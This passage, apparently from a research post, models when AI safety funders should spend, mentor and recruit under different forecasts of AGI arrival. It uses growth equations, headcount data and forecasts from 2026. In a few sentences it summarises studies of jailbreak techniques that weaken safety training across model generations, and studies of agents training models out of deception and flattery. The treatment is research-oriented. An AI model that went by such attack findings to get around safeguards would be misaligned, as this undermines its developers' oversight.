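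The late peak therefore depends on the field becoming about twenty times larger. If AI safety can't grow that much, the peak should come earlier. If the field grows 5% a year and success is proportional to the work done, effort on work that fades immediately would peak in about 2024, 2029 and 2041 under the three forecasts. Each date is at or after the mode of its forecast but before the median.

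### Low spending in the first years

The advice to crunch so little at the start comes from using a log-normal curve to forecast when AGI will arrive. The curve begins at zero, so it gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first year or two, whatever the planner thinks about recent progress. Cook and Corlouer noted that their results are fairly sensitive to this. They wrote that a forecast that gave some weight to the next few years would raise the initial rate, though the plan for later years would probably look similar.

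Under the 2040 forecast, a unit of short-lived work done on the first day is worth about 4% of what it would be worth if AGI were certain to arrive at once. If the planner moves a tenth of the probability into the next three years and spreads it evenly, that value more than doubles, to about 8%. With Cook's diminishing returns, the planner should then crunch roughly three times as much at the start, provided that saved capacity is worth about as much as before. If the three years pass without AGI, the extra probability is gone and the original plan applies again.

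The case for holding back today therefore depends on being confident that AI will not arrive soon, and that confidence was easier to find in 2022. Someone who expected AGI around 2040 could treat the next three years as nearly safe. But anyone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues about 2027 is already in the years the capacity was meant for, and by the same equations should crunch now.

### Saving money to buy AI labour

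A newer argument for a late peak is that safety researchers could buy large amounts of AI labour once AI systems are rapidly automating AI research, while people can still control them. This argument doesn't depend on work losing its value. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since moved to METR, called this period "crunch time" in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, summarised her as expecting it to last perhaps a year or less.

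At the time, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. Cotra thought that within a few years most of it might be better spent on computing power, so that AI systems could do the same kinds of work. She agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that the funder's best plan might be to have billions of dollars ready for crunch time and spend them very fast.

In the peak rule, saving a dollar has a higher return if the dollar buys more research each year. Suppose a dollar buys 10% more research every year and savings also earn an 8% financial return. Under the bell-curve forecast above, spending on lasting research then peaks after nearly 16 years instead of about 11. Cotra gave no rate for how quickly a dollar comes to buy more research, and 10% is low if AI systems come to do most of a researcher's job within a few years.

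The plan needs a window that people can recognise and use, which Cotra thought would have to last at least six months or a year. If an AI system went from useful to far beyond human ability within days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. AI systems might also become excellent at improving AI before they were good at anything else, which would leave little useful safety labour to buy.

Money may not be enough either, because a company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best systems to itself, or charge as much as it could earn by using the same computers to train a stronger model. Cotra suggested that funders could protect themselves against high prices by owning computer chips, or shares that rise with demand for chips, such as Nvidia's. She expected the leading companies to be close to each other in capability when crunch time begins, and to still be selling access to their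 systems, but she was very unsure what would happen after that.

Funders are also slow. A grant at Open Philanthropy usually began with a fairly junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval, a process nobody would use for a billion-dollar decision. Wiblin imagined leaders hesitating because they feared spending \$10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left. Cotra proposed that funders start early on a small scale. They should keep testing which parts of their grantees' work AI can do, account separately for spending on AI labour, and check whether its share of their budget is rising fast enough.

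Cook was pessimistic about money spent in a final warning period of about six months, guessing that doubling the budget would buy only 3.5% more research and 7% more influence. He thought people might panic, the most useful technical work might happen only inside secure facilities, and AI companies might resist outside pressure. But he also saw reasons for hope. Everyone would know much better what AGI looked like, and safety advocates could take risks with their reputation that they would avoid earlier. Buying AI labour would get around the shortage of people but not every delay, because, as Cotra pointed out, a hundred AI systems working in parallel still have to find one insight before they can look for the next.

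She said funders should start now on work that takes years and will be hard for AI systems to speed up, rather than wait for crunch time. Her examples were stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, and making the public familiar with the idea of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down. If crunch time lasts only six months, a treaty proposal that nobody has heard of will be useless, however much money its supporters have saved.

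### How long safety work stays useful

Those who want research early and those who want a late peak disagree most directly about how long research stays useful. Cook guesses that research loses 3% of its value a year, which gives it a half-life of 23 years. In thinking about this rate, he estimated that between 1% and 30% of today's research on large language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050.

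That answer implies that research loses value faster than the guessed 3% a year. Cook and Corlouer converted the percentages into annual rates by spreading the loss over 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, keeping 30% of the value means losing about 4% a year, and keeping 1% means losing about 16% a year. The guess is just below this range. It could still be right for safety research as a whole, if work on other subjects stays useful for longer than work on language models. Cook's own 90% range ran from 1% to 20%, and he warned that he had given some inputs no more than five minutes' thought.

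His guess of 25% a year gives influence a half-life of 2.8 years. An AI company that listens to safety researchers may fall behind its rivals, and as more companies build advanced AI, each relationship covers less of the industry. His 90% range for influence ran from 15% to 300% a year. At the top of that range, influence would lose half its value in under three months.

Some more recent evidence on research comes from the start of the 80,000 Hours interview, where Wiblin listed ideas that Cotra had discussed two and a half years earlier and that people were still using. They included METR's tests of what AI systems can do on their own, probes that read a model's internal activity to catch dangerous conversations, and monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The list shows that some ideas last for years in a fast-changing field, but not what fraction do, because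 Wiblin chose ideas that had succeeded. After two and a half years, work that fades at 25% a year keeps 54% of its value, and work that fades at 50% keeps 29%, so a few lasting ideas are consistent with any of Cook's rates.

Training methods may last longer than the safeguards made with them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and improved scores on three to five benchmarks. When the experimenters then applied a leading method for each behaviour to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the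 method still worked.

Only the recipe carried over to larger models, since each one needed its own training. The breadth of the search also mattered, because methods that agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise well. The result doesn't show that a recipe will work on later generations of models, and the target models were tiny by current standards, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A next-generation model may differ in its training data, its design and how people use it, and any of these differences could break a recipe that works across model sizes.

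The experiment also bears on what a field needs to save for later. An agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than \$1,000, excluding training hardware. The researchers who supplied ideas for comparison were paid \$150 an hour. If anyone can find a new recipe this cheaply, a field gains little by doing the work early, because it can easily replace an outdated recipe, but it also doesn't need a large reserve to do the work later. Chen and colleagues limited their claim to failures that people can already measure, and they still see a role for humans in choosing and building the benchmarks. Cotra expects today's benchmarks to reach their ceiling and harder ones to replace them, as has happened before.

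A model's safeguards can weaken before the model is replaced. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 56 techniques for getting around their safety training, and concluded that later training may systematically weaken a model's safeguards. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, may do the same. If so, a developer would have to repeat the safety work each time it adjusted a model. This fits a depreciation rate of 0.5 a year better than one of 3%, though the finding doesn't include an annual rate.

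If lessons about safeguards built up from one generation of models to the next, newer models should be steadily harder to attack. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) examined this in Google's Gemma family of open models by evolving a collection of attacks against one model and replaying it against the others. Old attacks that still succeed on a newer model suggest that the safety improvements in between were superficial. The study found that safety did not improve steadily. The evidence is thin because three runs per model are too few for a conventional significance test between any two models. It also can't show whether earlier lessons stopped working or the developer did not apply them.

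The recent evidence therefore supports different rates for ideas, recipes and safeguards. Estimating the annual rate would require following a method across several generations and measuring how much of its benefit remains, which none of these studies does. For influence, the planner still has only Cook's reasoning.

### How shelf life moves the peak

The table shows how many years from now spending peaks under the bell-curve forecast above, if success rises in proportion to the work. The 8% column applies to money invested in the market, and the 20% column applies to capacity that grows at the long-run rate in Cook's alternate model.

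| Loss of value | Half-life of the work | Peak with 8% growth | Peak with 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 11.4 | 16.5 |
| 3% a year (Cook's guess for research) | 23 years | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| 25% a year (his guess for influence) | 2.8 years | 14.5 | 18.1 |
| 50% a year (his guess for crunching) | 1.4 years | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| Everything at once | None | 17.0 | 20.0 |

The shelf life of research affects the timing of the peak less than the debate about it might suggest. At 8% growth, switching from research that never goes out of date to research that does so at Cook's rate for crunching moves the peak by four years. Raising growth from 8% to 20% moves the peak for lasting research by five years, which puts even that peak after the most likely arrival date. Much of the difference between Cook and Corlouer's two models may therefore come from their growth rates. In the alternate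 model, capacity grows by 20% a year in the long run, while in the main model the fund's growth slows to 8.5%.

Uncertainty about how quickly research loses value matters even less. With 8% growth, the peak moves only from about year 12 to year 14 as the rate of loss goes from 1% to 20% a year, which is Cook's 90% range.

A late peak also means that AI often arrives before the field reaches it. This happens in about three-quarters of cases with 20% growth and work that fades at 50% a year, and in about a quarter with 8% growth and lasting research. The plan with the later peak is worth this risk because the field is so much larger in the remaining cases. A planner who doubts the growth would face the same risk without expecting that benefit.

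A funder who pays for research, influence and safeguards from one investment fund would stagger the peaks in spending on each. At 8% growth, the first and last peaks are only about three years apart, because even the work that loses its value fastest has to be done before AI arrives.

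## How fast the field can grow when newcomers need mentors

The best date for the peak depends more on the growth rate than on how long the work stays useful, but the calculations so far use assumed growth rates, mostly 8% for money and 20% for people and skills. For people, the rate depends on how many newcomers a mentor can train, how long the training takes and how many experienced people leave.

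### Growth with a training delay

Suppose that each full-time mentor takes on b newcomers a year who go on to work independently. Their training takes τ (tau) years, and a fraction a of the independent people leaves each year. If everyone in the field mentors, the people who become independent today are those who started τ years ago:

N′(t) = bN(t − τ) − aN(t)

A field that grows steadily at rate g was smaller τ years ago by a factor of e^(−gτ). Dividing the equation by N(t) therefore gives

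g + a = b × e^(−gτ)

This is the fastest steady growth a field can achieve through its own training. If some people do direct work instead of mentoring, the right-hand side shrinks and g falls.

Suppose a mentor produces one independent colleague every two years (b = 0.5) and 5% of people leave each year. The continuously compounded growth rate is then about 21% a year if training takes three years, 31% if it takes one, and 45% if there is no delay. Over a calendar year, the field therefore grows by about 24% with three years' training and 37% with one.

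The table gives the fastest growth rate for other values of b, again with 5% leaving each year.

| Newcomers per mentor per year | Three years' training | One year's training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 31% |
| 1 | 33% | 54% |

Starting from b = 0.5 and three years' training, doubling the number of newcomers each mentor takes on a year helps growth about as much as cutting the training to one year. But in the table, a mentor takes on the same number of people a year however long they stay. If the limit is instead how many people a mentor can supervise at once, shorter training also lets each mentor take on more people a year. For example, a mentor who can supervise 1.5 trainees at once takes on 0.5 a year when training lasts three years and 1.5 a year when it lasts one. Cutting the training from three years to one then raises the fastest growth rate from 21% to about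 70%.

A field that has not been training anyone will shrink before it grows. If 100 people all start mentoring today and training takes three years, departures reduce the field to 86 before the first trainees finish. The field is back above 100 about four months later and reaches 129 by the end of the fourth year. A funder who judged this effort after two years would see its costs but no finished trainees.

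The delay also affects when mentoring stops being worthwhile. If AI will arrive in exactly m years, a year of mentoring produces b people who each work for m − τ years, while a year of direct work produces one year of work. The two are equal when b(m − τ) = 1, so mentoring stops paying when

m = τ + 1/b

With b at 0.5 and nobody leaving, the best time to stop mentoring is five years before arrival if training takes three years, and three years before if training takes one year. The simpler switching rule, 1/g, gives about 4.1 and 2.8 years, so a planner who used it would stop about ten months too late in the first case and two months too late in the second. A 5% leaving rate moves the best stopping date only about six weeks earlier.

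When the arrival date is uncertain, a trainee may not finish in time. In the invented six-year forecast, someone who starts training at the beginning of year 1 has a 90% chance of finishing before AI arrives if training takes one year, but only a 52% chance if it takes three. If the hazard is a constant h, mentoring and direct work are equally good when h + a = b × e^(−hτ). This is the growth equation with h in place of g, so mentoring is better when the hazard is below the field's maximum growth rate. In the example, that limit is 21% with three years of training and 31% with one. Putting more than half of the probability on a single year implies a hazard in that year far above both limits.

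### Fewer recruits and busier mentors

The equation allows growth to continue forever, but only so many people are able and interested enough to join. Suppose b falls in proportion to the share of this pool that has already joined. Once half the pool has joined, each mentor finds only 0.25 newcomers a year. With three years' training, growth then drops to about 12% a year, and mentoring stops being worthwhile seven years before a known arrival instead of five. When 80% have joined, growth is about 4% and mentoring stops being worthwhile 13 years before arrival. The field stops growing at 90%, when newcomers only replace those who leave.

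Recruiting should therefore peak earlier when the pool of potential recruits is small. The calculation understates this effect, because each recruit leaves fewer people for later mentors to find. Spending on direct work should also peak earlier, because the rising hazard reaches the falling growth rate sooner.

Overloaded mentors slow the field's growth even when recruits are plentiful. A mentor who takes one newcomer a year might bring half of them to independence, while a mentor who takes three might bring only a tenth. Taking three would triple the intake but lower b from 0.5 to 0.3 and the field's growth rate from 21% to 14%.

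Newcomers may also be able to do useful work before they can train someone else. If they need one year to become useful and another three before they can mentor, the field's fastest possible growth rate falls from 31% to 17%. Existing mentors should still keep mentoring until three years before a known arrival date, because their trainees will be useful after a year.

### How many people work on AI safety

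Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed counts of the field, beginning with *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). He measured staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. He repeated the count in September 2025.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth between the two counts | Growth rate from his fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
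| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | none given |

For the 2025 count, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. He estimated how many staff each had from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He found 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best. He used a straight line for the non-technical data. A straight line has no constant growth rate, so the 30% can only be a rough average.

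The fitted rates are lower partly because they describe 2010 to 2025, while the two totals cover only the last three of those years. McAleese also gave each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. Google DeepMind, for instance, has 30 safety researchers in the data from 2010 onwards. With this method, the technical organisations on his list that existed by 2022 had about 400 people that year, a third more than he counted at the time. Growth from 400 to the 620 he lists for 2025 is only about 15% a year.

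Comparing the two totals probably exaggerates growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list. For technical staff, a growth rate between 15% and 26% is more credible than either end of that range. The 71% figure for non-technical staff is the least reliable because it starts from only 100 people, so a few omissions in 2022 would change it a lot.

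The size of the field is uncertain too. McAleese's readers pointed out that he missed Chinese research groups, university researchers who don't use the safety label and people who divide their time between safety and other work. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese counted. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought his count there was too high, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he included did relevant work. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards and guessed that the 2025 count was too low by 50–100%.

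80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2021, now have full-time AI safety roles. If McAleese's total were right, one organisation's former students would make up most of the field, which is another sign that the total is too low.

Growth of 40% a year would be faster than the three-year example allows, even if everyone mentored and nobody did research. A field can exceed that limit by hiring people who learned their skills elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, set up in 2023 and 2024, account for about 125 of the 700-person increase in McAleese's totals. A new government office can recruit experienced officials, lawyers and engineers, whom safety mentors don't have to train from the beginning.

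Conference papers show the same pattern more recently. A language model classified every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, based on its title and abstract. It labelled 370 papers as AI safety in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 so far in 2026, with NeurIPS still to come. AI safety papers rose from 4.2% of all accepted papers in 2024 to 8.3% so far in 2026.

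Most of these papers came from outside the dedicated field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The classifier could not measure how much a paper bears on catastrophic risk, and some authors may have relabelled work they would have done anyway. Still, researchers who switch from other subjects can increase safety research much faster than a three-year training pipeline can. This growth depends on how many of them want to switch, so it doesn't compound the way training mentors does.

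### Plenty of applicants, too few supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. Technical organisations described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior person could mentor only a few juniors before quality suffered, even when there was money for more. Organisations therefore preferred people who could set their own direction and contribute at once, and they relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

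MATS Research runs a training programme itself and chose which organisations to interview. It presents the findings as impressions from those interviews, few of which were with people in governance. A shortage of mentors also doesn't seem to be the only limit on growth, since a few larger organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

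Demand for places in training programmes is strong. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 programme and 126 offers, or 5.7%. Only 804 applicants reached mentor review, and mentors put 189 on their ranked lists. The programme planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. A shortage of interested people is therefore not yet limiting growth, although the figures don't show how many of those rejected could have become good researchers.

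MATS isn't limited by a shortage of willing mentors either. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the programme, reports that applications from mentors were rising 2.2-fold a year and those from prospective fellows 1.8-fold, while "deployed research talent" grew by only 25% a year. The main bottleneck therefore seems to come after the fellowship, when someone has to employ new researchers and supervise them for years.

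80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows in 2026. If the field has 1,100 members, as McAleese estimates, it would need about 330 entrants to grow by 25% while losing 5% of its members, or one entrant for every seven fellows. If the field is twice that size, it would need two for every seven. Some fellows already work in the field or attend several programmes, so the rest are not all people who tried and failed to join it. Even so, doubling the number of fellowships might do little for growth unless organisations could also take on more of the people who complete them.

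Part-time programmes have expanded even faster. SPAR, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors online for three months, offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, nearly double the previous round, and more than 130 in spring 2026. Mentors give between two and ten hours a week. At five hours a week, a project takes about 65 hours of a mentor's time, so a full-time mentor could supervise about 28 projects a year. If each project had one trainee, and one trainee in 50 became an independent researcher because of it, b would be above 0.5. This estimate leaves out the supervision trainees need afterwards, which the interviews suggest is the scarce part.

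Kidd wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow six times larger. A tenfold increase needs growth of 33% a year and a hundredfold increase needs 78%, which is higher than the rate possible in any row of the earlier table. He regards the shortage of founders and training organisations as the main constraint, and proposes adding more of both. New organisations would add jobs, but each also needs some of the same senior people as its first staff, so they may slow growth elsewhere at first.

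Kidd is not worried that faster growth would lower the field's quality. He argues that later programmes and grantmakers can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that most talented people are still outside the field. He also says that MATS fellows' mentor ratings, job placements and coding-test scores have consistently improved. A critic answered that these measures reflect machine learning skill, which AI companies pay for, and are weak evidence of whether someone cares about catastrophic risk or can tell which problems matter.

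Both could be right, because a fellow can be excellent at running experiments and poor at choosing them. The field's growth depends on how many fellows go on to supervise others well, which scores at the end of a three-month project can't measure.

### How long training takes now that AI tools help

The short programmes are consistent with Bergal's observation that some recruits do useful work in less than a year. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives participants four months of full-time research, and more than 80% of participants in one earlier cohort produced papers. Some MATS fellows continue with their mentors for at least another six months.

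A fellow who has published a paper may still need a mentor. Some organisations that MATS Research interviewed found that three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision. The Anthropic fellows had direct mentoring throughout their programme. In the model, the training time τ ends when the mentor can move on to someone else, so a fellow who publishes after four months but needs guidance for two more years has a training time of more than two years. Programmes rarely report when that guidance ends.

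How fast the field can grow depends heavily on the type of work, which averages over the whole field would hide. Companies that build the most advanced models also need engineers to put safety methods into their products without making the models worse at other tasks. According to MATS Research, this takes senior engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry, and the companies mostly fill these jobs from their own staff. Newcomers to policy need to know how government works in practice, which they learn best by working in it.

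Some people become mentors quickly. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, so a successful MATS scholar could supervise part-time soon after finishing the program. That would remove much of the delay between becoming useful and becoming a mentor, at least for beginners' projects. But employers say they lack people who can lead a team, and this route doesn't produce them.

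AI tools could shorten training by explaining unfamiliar material and writing code that a beginner could not. In the discussion of Bergal's argument, one reader expected models to fill many gaps in newcomers' knowledge, so that nobody would need five years of research experience to contribute. The interviews suggest that newcomers will need more skill than this reader expected. Senior engineers got much more from AI tools because they recognised badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and left colleagues with work to redo. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about what to investigate.

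These expectations need a separate test. The interviewer told a reader that nobody had formally assessed how well the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, though he thought the main categories remained sound. The interviews also took place before the strongest current AI systems existed, so the timing could already be out of date. Neither side has measured how long comparable recruits took to become independent before and after these systems arrived.

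AI agents may affect mentors more than trainees. Many mentors take on juniors partly because juniors run experiments for them. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment cost about \$4 an hour, and if such agents do this work well, mentors who want results have less reason to accept trainees. Newcomers would then learn faster but find fewer places. If training fell from three years to one and b fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the fastest growth rate would fall from 21% to 16%.

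If instead the tools save mentors time and mentors spend it on teaching, b could rise. Funders can influence this by paying for mentoring as a job in itself, so that mentoring no longer depends on what trainees contribute to a mentor's project.

### When trainees outnumber permanent posts

Professors can train more researchers than universities have permanent jobs for. In *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013) estimated that a new engineering professor in the US will train an average of 7.8 PhDs over a career. They adapted this measure from one used in population studies, the average number of daughters a newborn girl will have in her lifetime. If the number of professors stays constant, only one of those 7.8 graduates can take the professor's place, so about 12.8% of graduates can get academic posts.

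The growth equation shows how fast the number of professors could grow if there were posts for all their students. A professor who trains 7.8 graduates over a 30-year career trains about 0.26 a year. If each graduate could start supervising after six years' training, the number of professors would grow by about 10% a year. Supervision would allow this growth, but universities create posts much more slowly.

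*Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (2024) found that the figure rose by an average of 8.6% a year from 2006, then barely changed between 2015 and 2021. It ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering. A single average for AI safety could be just as misleading if, say, there were far more people trained in interpretability than jobs for them, but too few people trained in policy.

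A safety field whose budget stopped growing would soon be in a similar position. With b at 0.5 and 5% of members leaving each year, a tenth of the members could train enough newcomers to replace those who left. If every member kept mentoring, nine out of ten trainees would find no vacancy. They could work in ordinary AI companies, just as many PhD graduates do well outside universities, but the safety field would lose most of what it had hoped to gain from them.

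A sudden increase in funding can cause this problem. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from \$13.6 billion in 1998 to \$27.1 billion in 2003. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* says the increase surprised biomedical scientists and was partly meant to expand the research workforce. The budget had already grown by about 9% a year since 1970, according to *The writing on the wall*, and growth rose to nearly 15% a year during the doubling.

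Laboratories needed researchers at once, but a PhD takes years. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* cites evidence that the rapid rise in the number of postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary jobs after a PhD, came largely from people trained abroad. Permanent faculty posts did not increase to match. The AI safety field has also grown faster than its own training would allow by taking in people from elsewhere, and its temporary places may likewise expand sooner than its long-term ones.

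Universities responded to the money by hiring more investigators and building laboratories, many of which relied on future NIH grants. *The writing on the wall* describes a feedback loop in which these investigators attracted more trainees to do the work, which increased competition for grants. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* reports that demand for research money far exceeded the supply by the end of the doubling. The budget then stayed flat for almost a decade, and the share of applications that won NIH funding fell to historic lows between 2003 and 2013.

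The 2008 recession and federal budget cuts in 2013 added to the problems caused by the doubling. In 1998, a Research Council report had already recommended restraint in the growth of life-science graduate programmes. Garrison and Deschamps (2014), in *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, found that the number of physicians entering research careers had been falling for decades, with only a temporary pause. On average, physician-scientists also received their first major grant at a later age than in the 1980s.

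The AI safety field could face a similar shock if Anthropic employees began donating large sums, as some people in the field expect. If funders paid mainly for short fellowships, many trainees would be looking for jobs a year or two later. If they also paid for senior supervisors and promised several years of salaries, more of those trainees could stay in the field, though it would grow less at first.

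The timing of recruitment matters most for a funder with a hump-shaped plan, who intends to cut spending if AI does not arrive in the years when it seems most likely. People who start a three-year training just before the cut will finish when the field is shrinking, so recruitment should slow about three years before the planned cut, even though direct work may still be rising then. If training takes one year, recruitment can continue for two more years, and the funder will know more about whether AI is close when deciding whether to slow it.

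## Where the peak falls for different arrival forecasts

A funder who wants to slow recruitment three years before a planned cut needs a date for the cut, and that date depends on the arrival forecast. In the simplest forecast with a rising hazard, the hazard is zero today and rises by the same amount every year. The median determines the rest of this forecast, so the median and a growth rate are enough to calculate a date from either the peak rule or the switching rule.

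### A hazard that rises in a straight line

If the hazard is ct, the survival probability is e^(−ct²/2). It falls to one half at the median, m, so c equals 2 ln 2 / m², or about 1.39 / m². With a median ten years away, the hazard rises by about 1.4 percentage points a year and reaches 14% in year ten.

Spending on work that never goes out of date peaks when the hazard equals r, the growth rate of the saved resource. Solving ct = r gives

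t = r × m² / (2 ln 2)

Doubling the growth rate doubles the wait until the peak, but doubling the median arrival time quadruples it. A resource growing at rate r doubles every (ln 2)/r years, so the ratio of the wait until the peak to the median is half the number of doublings before the median. The peak therefore comes before the median exactly when the resource, left alone, would double fewer than two times by then. That means a median less than 6.9 years away at 20% growth, or less than 17.3 years away at 8%.

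For work that dates at once, the peak comes when p(t) is falling at rate r, which under this forecast happens at

t = (r + √(r² + 4c)) / (2c)

The switching date for people is when the expected remaining time falls to 1/g. It has no equally simple formula, but a computer can find it. The table uses 20% for both r and g, and all dates are in years from now.

| Median arrival | Peak for lasting work | Peak for work that dates at once | People switch to direct work | Chance that AI has not arrived by the lasting-work peak |
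|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | at once | 88% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 3.4 | 49% |
| 10 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 24% |
| 15 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 | 4% |
| 20 | 57.7 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 0.3% |

If the median forecast puts AI's arrival five years away, people should switch from recruiting to direct work after about four months, because the expected wait at the start is 5.3 years, barely more than the five years one person needs to train another. If the median is ten years away, they should keep recruiting for slightly more than ten years, so in just over half of cases AI arrives before anyone has done direct work.

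Shelf life matters less than how fast the resource grows, as it did under the earlier bell-curve forecast. In the ten-year row, the two peaks are only four years apart. Under the same forecast, a funder whose money earns 8% should reach peak spending on lasting work after 5.8 years, so that spending could already be falling while the field is still recruiting.

### The same median with a different shape

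Two planners whose forecasts have the same median arrival date can still need very different plans. Every forecast in the next table has a median ten years away, and growth is again 20%.

| Shape of the forecast | Peak for lasting work | Peak for work that dates at once | People switch to direct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 6.9% | none | none | never |
| Log-normal, middle half from 6.2 to 16 years | none | none | never |
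| Straight-line hazard, middle half from 6.4 to 14.1 years | 14.4 | 18.4 | 10.3 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 years | 9.0 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 year | 8.7 | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| Date known exactly | at arrival | at arrival | 5.0 |

When the date is nearly certain, spending rises almost until AI arrives, because waiting carries little risk and saved resources keep growing. If the forecast has a standard deviation of three months, spending on lasting work peaks about six months before the expected date. If the planner knows the date exactly, spending climbs until the last day.

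The log-normal and straight-line forecasts have nearly the same middle half, but only one produces a peak because their late tails differ. The straight-line hazard passes 20% in year 14 and keeps climbing, while the log-normal hazard never rises above about 12%. A forecaster who reports only a median and a middle half leaves out the late tail, which is needed to choose between these plans.

Under a nearer log-normal forecast, spending on lasting work can peak, fall and then rise again. If the median is five years away and the middle half runs from 3.1 to 8 years, the hazard passes 20% after 3.3 years, reaches about 23% around year six, and drops below 20% after about 13 years. With η at 0.5, spending peaks at 3.3 years, falls by about 30% over the next decade and then climbs again. The second rise matters only in the 8% of cases where AI has not arrived by then. The rise also requires growth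 to slow eventually, because no best plan exists if a resource grows at 20% forever while the hazard falls towards zero.

Uncertainty between two theories of AI progress can have the same effect on a shorter timescale. Suppose a planner gives equal credence to constant hazards of 60% and 5% a year. The overall hazard starts at 32.5%. Each month without AI is evidence for the slower theory, and after about 1.8 years the overall hazard falls below 20%. The planner should cut spending on lasting work for nearly two years and then let it grow again, although spending would not change direction under either theory alone.

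### Turning the 2026 forecasts into hazards

A forecaster who gives a probability P that AI arrives within n years implies an average hazard of −ln(1 − P)/n over that period. The peak rule requires this continuous rate. For example, a rate of 92% a year corresponds to a 60% chance over twelve months.

The nearest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They call such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI. With less than 14 months left until 2028, the forecast implies an average hazard of 38–92% a year.

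They used several methods to date the earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate of current acceleration gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating from AI company staff's reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The difference hardly affects a planner who treats this milestone as the deadline, because even with a median of mid-2028, a straight-line hazard and 20% growth, the peak for lasting work is less than five months away.

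Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mainly discussed an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

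The result is sensitive to the uplift at which the trend starts. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds about a year.

In that update, Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. These two forecasts imply an average hazard of 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year for the following five years. He thought the model's own figures, 70% and nearly 90%, were too confident. In an answer to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave a reason to expect a long late tail: computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly further in the future.

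Forecasts from larger groups are later. On 26 July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a stricter standard. If these are medians, they imply average hazard rates of 33% and 11% a year.

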